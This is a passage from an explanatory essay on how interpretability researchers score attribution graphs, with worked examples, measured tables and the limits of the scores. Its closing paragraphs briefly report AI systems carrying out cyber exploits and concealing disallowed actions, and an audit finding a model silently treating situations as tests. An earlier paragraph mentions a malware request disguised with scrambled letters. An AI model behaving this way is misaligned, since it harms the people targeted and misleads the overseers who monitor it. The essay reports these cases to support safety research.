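| Output | 6 from Q, 2 from P, 2 from an error node | 10 | 0.80 | 1 |

Two paths lead from the token to the output. The path through P alone has an influence of 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, and the path through P and then Q has 0.8 · 0.75 · 0.6 = 0.36. The replacement score is their sum, 0.52. Graph completeness is

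(0.65 · 0.80 + 0.60 · 0.75 + 1 · 0.80) / (0.65 + 0.60 + 1) ≈ 0.79

The scores differ because graph completeness is computed one step at a time, while the replacement score counts only paths that go through readable nodes at every step. If every node received 80% of its input from readable nodes, graph completeness would be 0.8 however deep the graph was. The replacement score would be 0.64 if all paths had two steps and 0.41 if they had four.

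### Reported values

For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a graph completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The individual steps were about equally well explained, so the difference in replacement probably comes mostly from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. This is only a rough check, since the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

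A graph can get a better replacement score by skipping steps that the model really takes, so shorter paths aren't necessarily more faithful. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven learned features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph collapses into layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model builds up the answer through such a chain, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. Lange and colleagues went further in 2026, arguing that training pushes cross-layer transcoders toward unfaithful circuits.

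Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors. For a made-up acronym, the trade-off was:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues simplify the diagrams in their case studies further, grouping related learned features and leaving out necessary but uninteresting ones, such as those that recognise a maths problem. They deliberately didn't score these diagrams, so the scores don't cover the version of the explanation that most readers see.

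Other work scores simplified graphs but changes the definition of the scores. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps the most influential learned features, typically 200 to 700 out of 600 to 5,000, and groups them by concept. It uses the scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. Only influence through grouped features counts as explained in these scores, so a graph completeness of 0.8 is a stronger result than 0.8 on the full graph.

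The most recent measurements are from November 2026. Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of limiting the number of active learned features in a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model. All four had 32,768 learned features per layer, and the scores are averages over the same 100 prompts:

| Which learned features may be active | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Graph completeness |
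|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those above a learned threshold (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The strongest 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| The strongest across all layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| The strongest 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | **0.617** | **0.902** |

In the best case, about 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The best and worst methods differ by only 0.013 in graph completeness. JumpReLU has the second-highest replacement score despite having the largest reconstruction error, so the score depends on more than accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's high score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more readable paths.

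*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) scored graphs for 300 conversations, using learned features that summarise a whole turn. Features trained jointly for turns and single tokens scored better than single-token features combined afterwards, although their error on single tokens was slightly higher (0.167 against 0.162).

The choice of prompts probably matters too. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model predicted the correct next token, and excluded trivially easy ones. The averages therefore describe how well the graphs explain the model's correct predictions, and may not hold for its mistakes.

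### What the scores leave out

The easiest way to get a perfect replacement score is to use all of the model's own neurons. Nothing is reconstructed, so there are no errors, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the score as 1.0. But a graph of every neuron is about as hard to read as the full list of arithmetic operations that Gilpin and colleagues described. A fair comparison of neurons and transcoders uses the same number of active units for each. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons on 30 prompts, but TopK transcoders did not.

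Taking absolute values can also make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose an output of 10 receives 50 and −49 from two learned features and 9 from an error node. The learned features contribute a net 1 of the 10 units, but their share of the total in absolute value is 99/108, or 92%.

Attention is a more serious omission. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the logit for "Sally", but not that the model looked there because the word before it was "Aunt". When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traces the answer back to the letter B without showing how the model picked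 out 1945. This omission doesn't lower either score, because attention patterns aren't nodes and can't count as errors.

The graph also omits learned features that are inactive because something suppressed them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features. This suppression helps explain why the model answers a question, but a graph of active features doesn't show the suppressed features unless a researcher adds them by hand.

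Even a graph with no error nodes could describe the wrong mechanism, because the transcoder learns to match the MLPs' outputs and may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing learned features and observing how the original model responded. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one learned feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. That is reasonably good evidence that the graphs are broadly correct. However, when they perturbed the corrected model and the original in the same way, the two responses were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

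The scores are more useful for finding failures. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. They use the scores to find such prompts and to track progress in training transcoders, but say they don't regard the scores as fundamental quantities to optimise.

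A graph also usually explains only the most likely next tokens. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) searched for the subgraph of a given size that best reproduces a model's full output distribution. A small subgraph, mostly from early layers, could reconstruct the most likely tokens, but refining the rest of the distribution took much denser computation. The share of the model that a small explanation covers therefore depends on how much of the output it has to explain.

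### Moving away from full explanation

One response to the error nodes is to avoid the second network. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together, and that most neurons are understandable even in very large models. His company, Goodfire, reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) discusses this figure and notes that a central purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text is weak evidence about such situations, because the discarded activations may matter most on rare inputs.

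Other researchers have set less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to AI safety. Anthropic's team, which had developed attribution graphs, made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's main focus had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

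Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and Lindsey also cites urgency. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to find out why.

The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. It already uses such tools in monitors, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude treated a situation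 as a test without saying so, and other methods supported these findings.

The rebuilding error measures how much information the description loses, so it plays a role similar to that of the error nodes. However, training explicitly rewards only accurate rebuilding, not whether the descriptions are true or readable. The second model could in principle recover information from quirks of wording that a human reader would miss, so a small error doesn't guarantee that the reader gets the same information.
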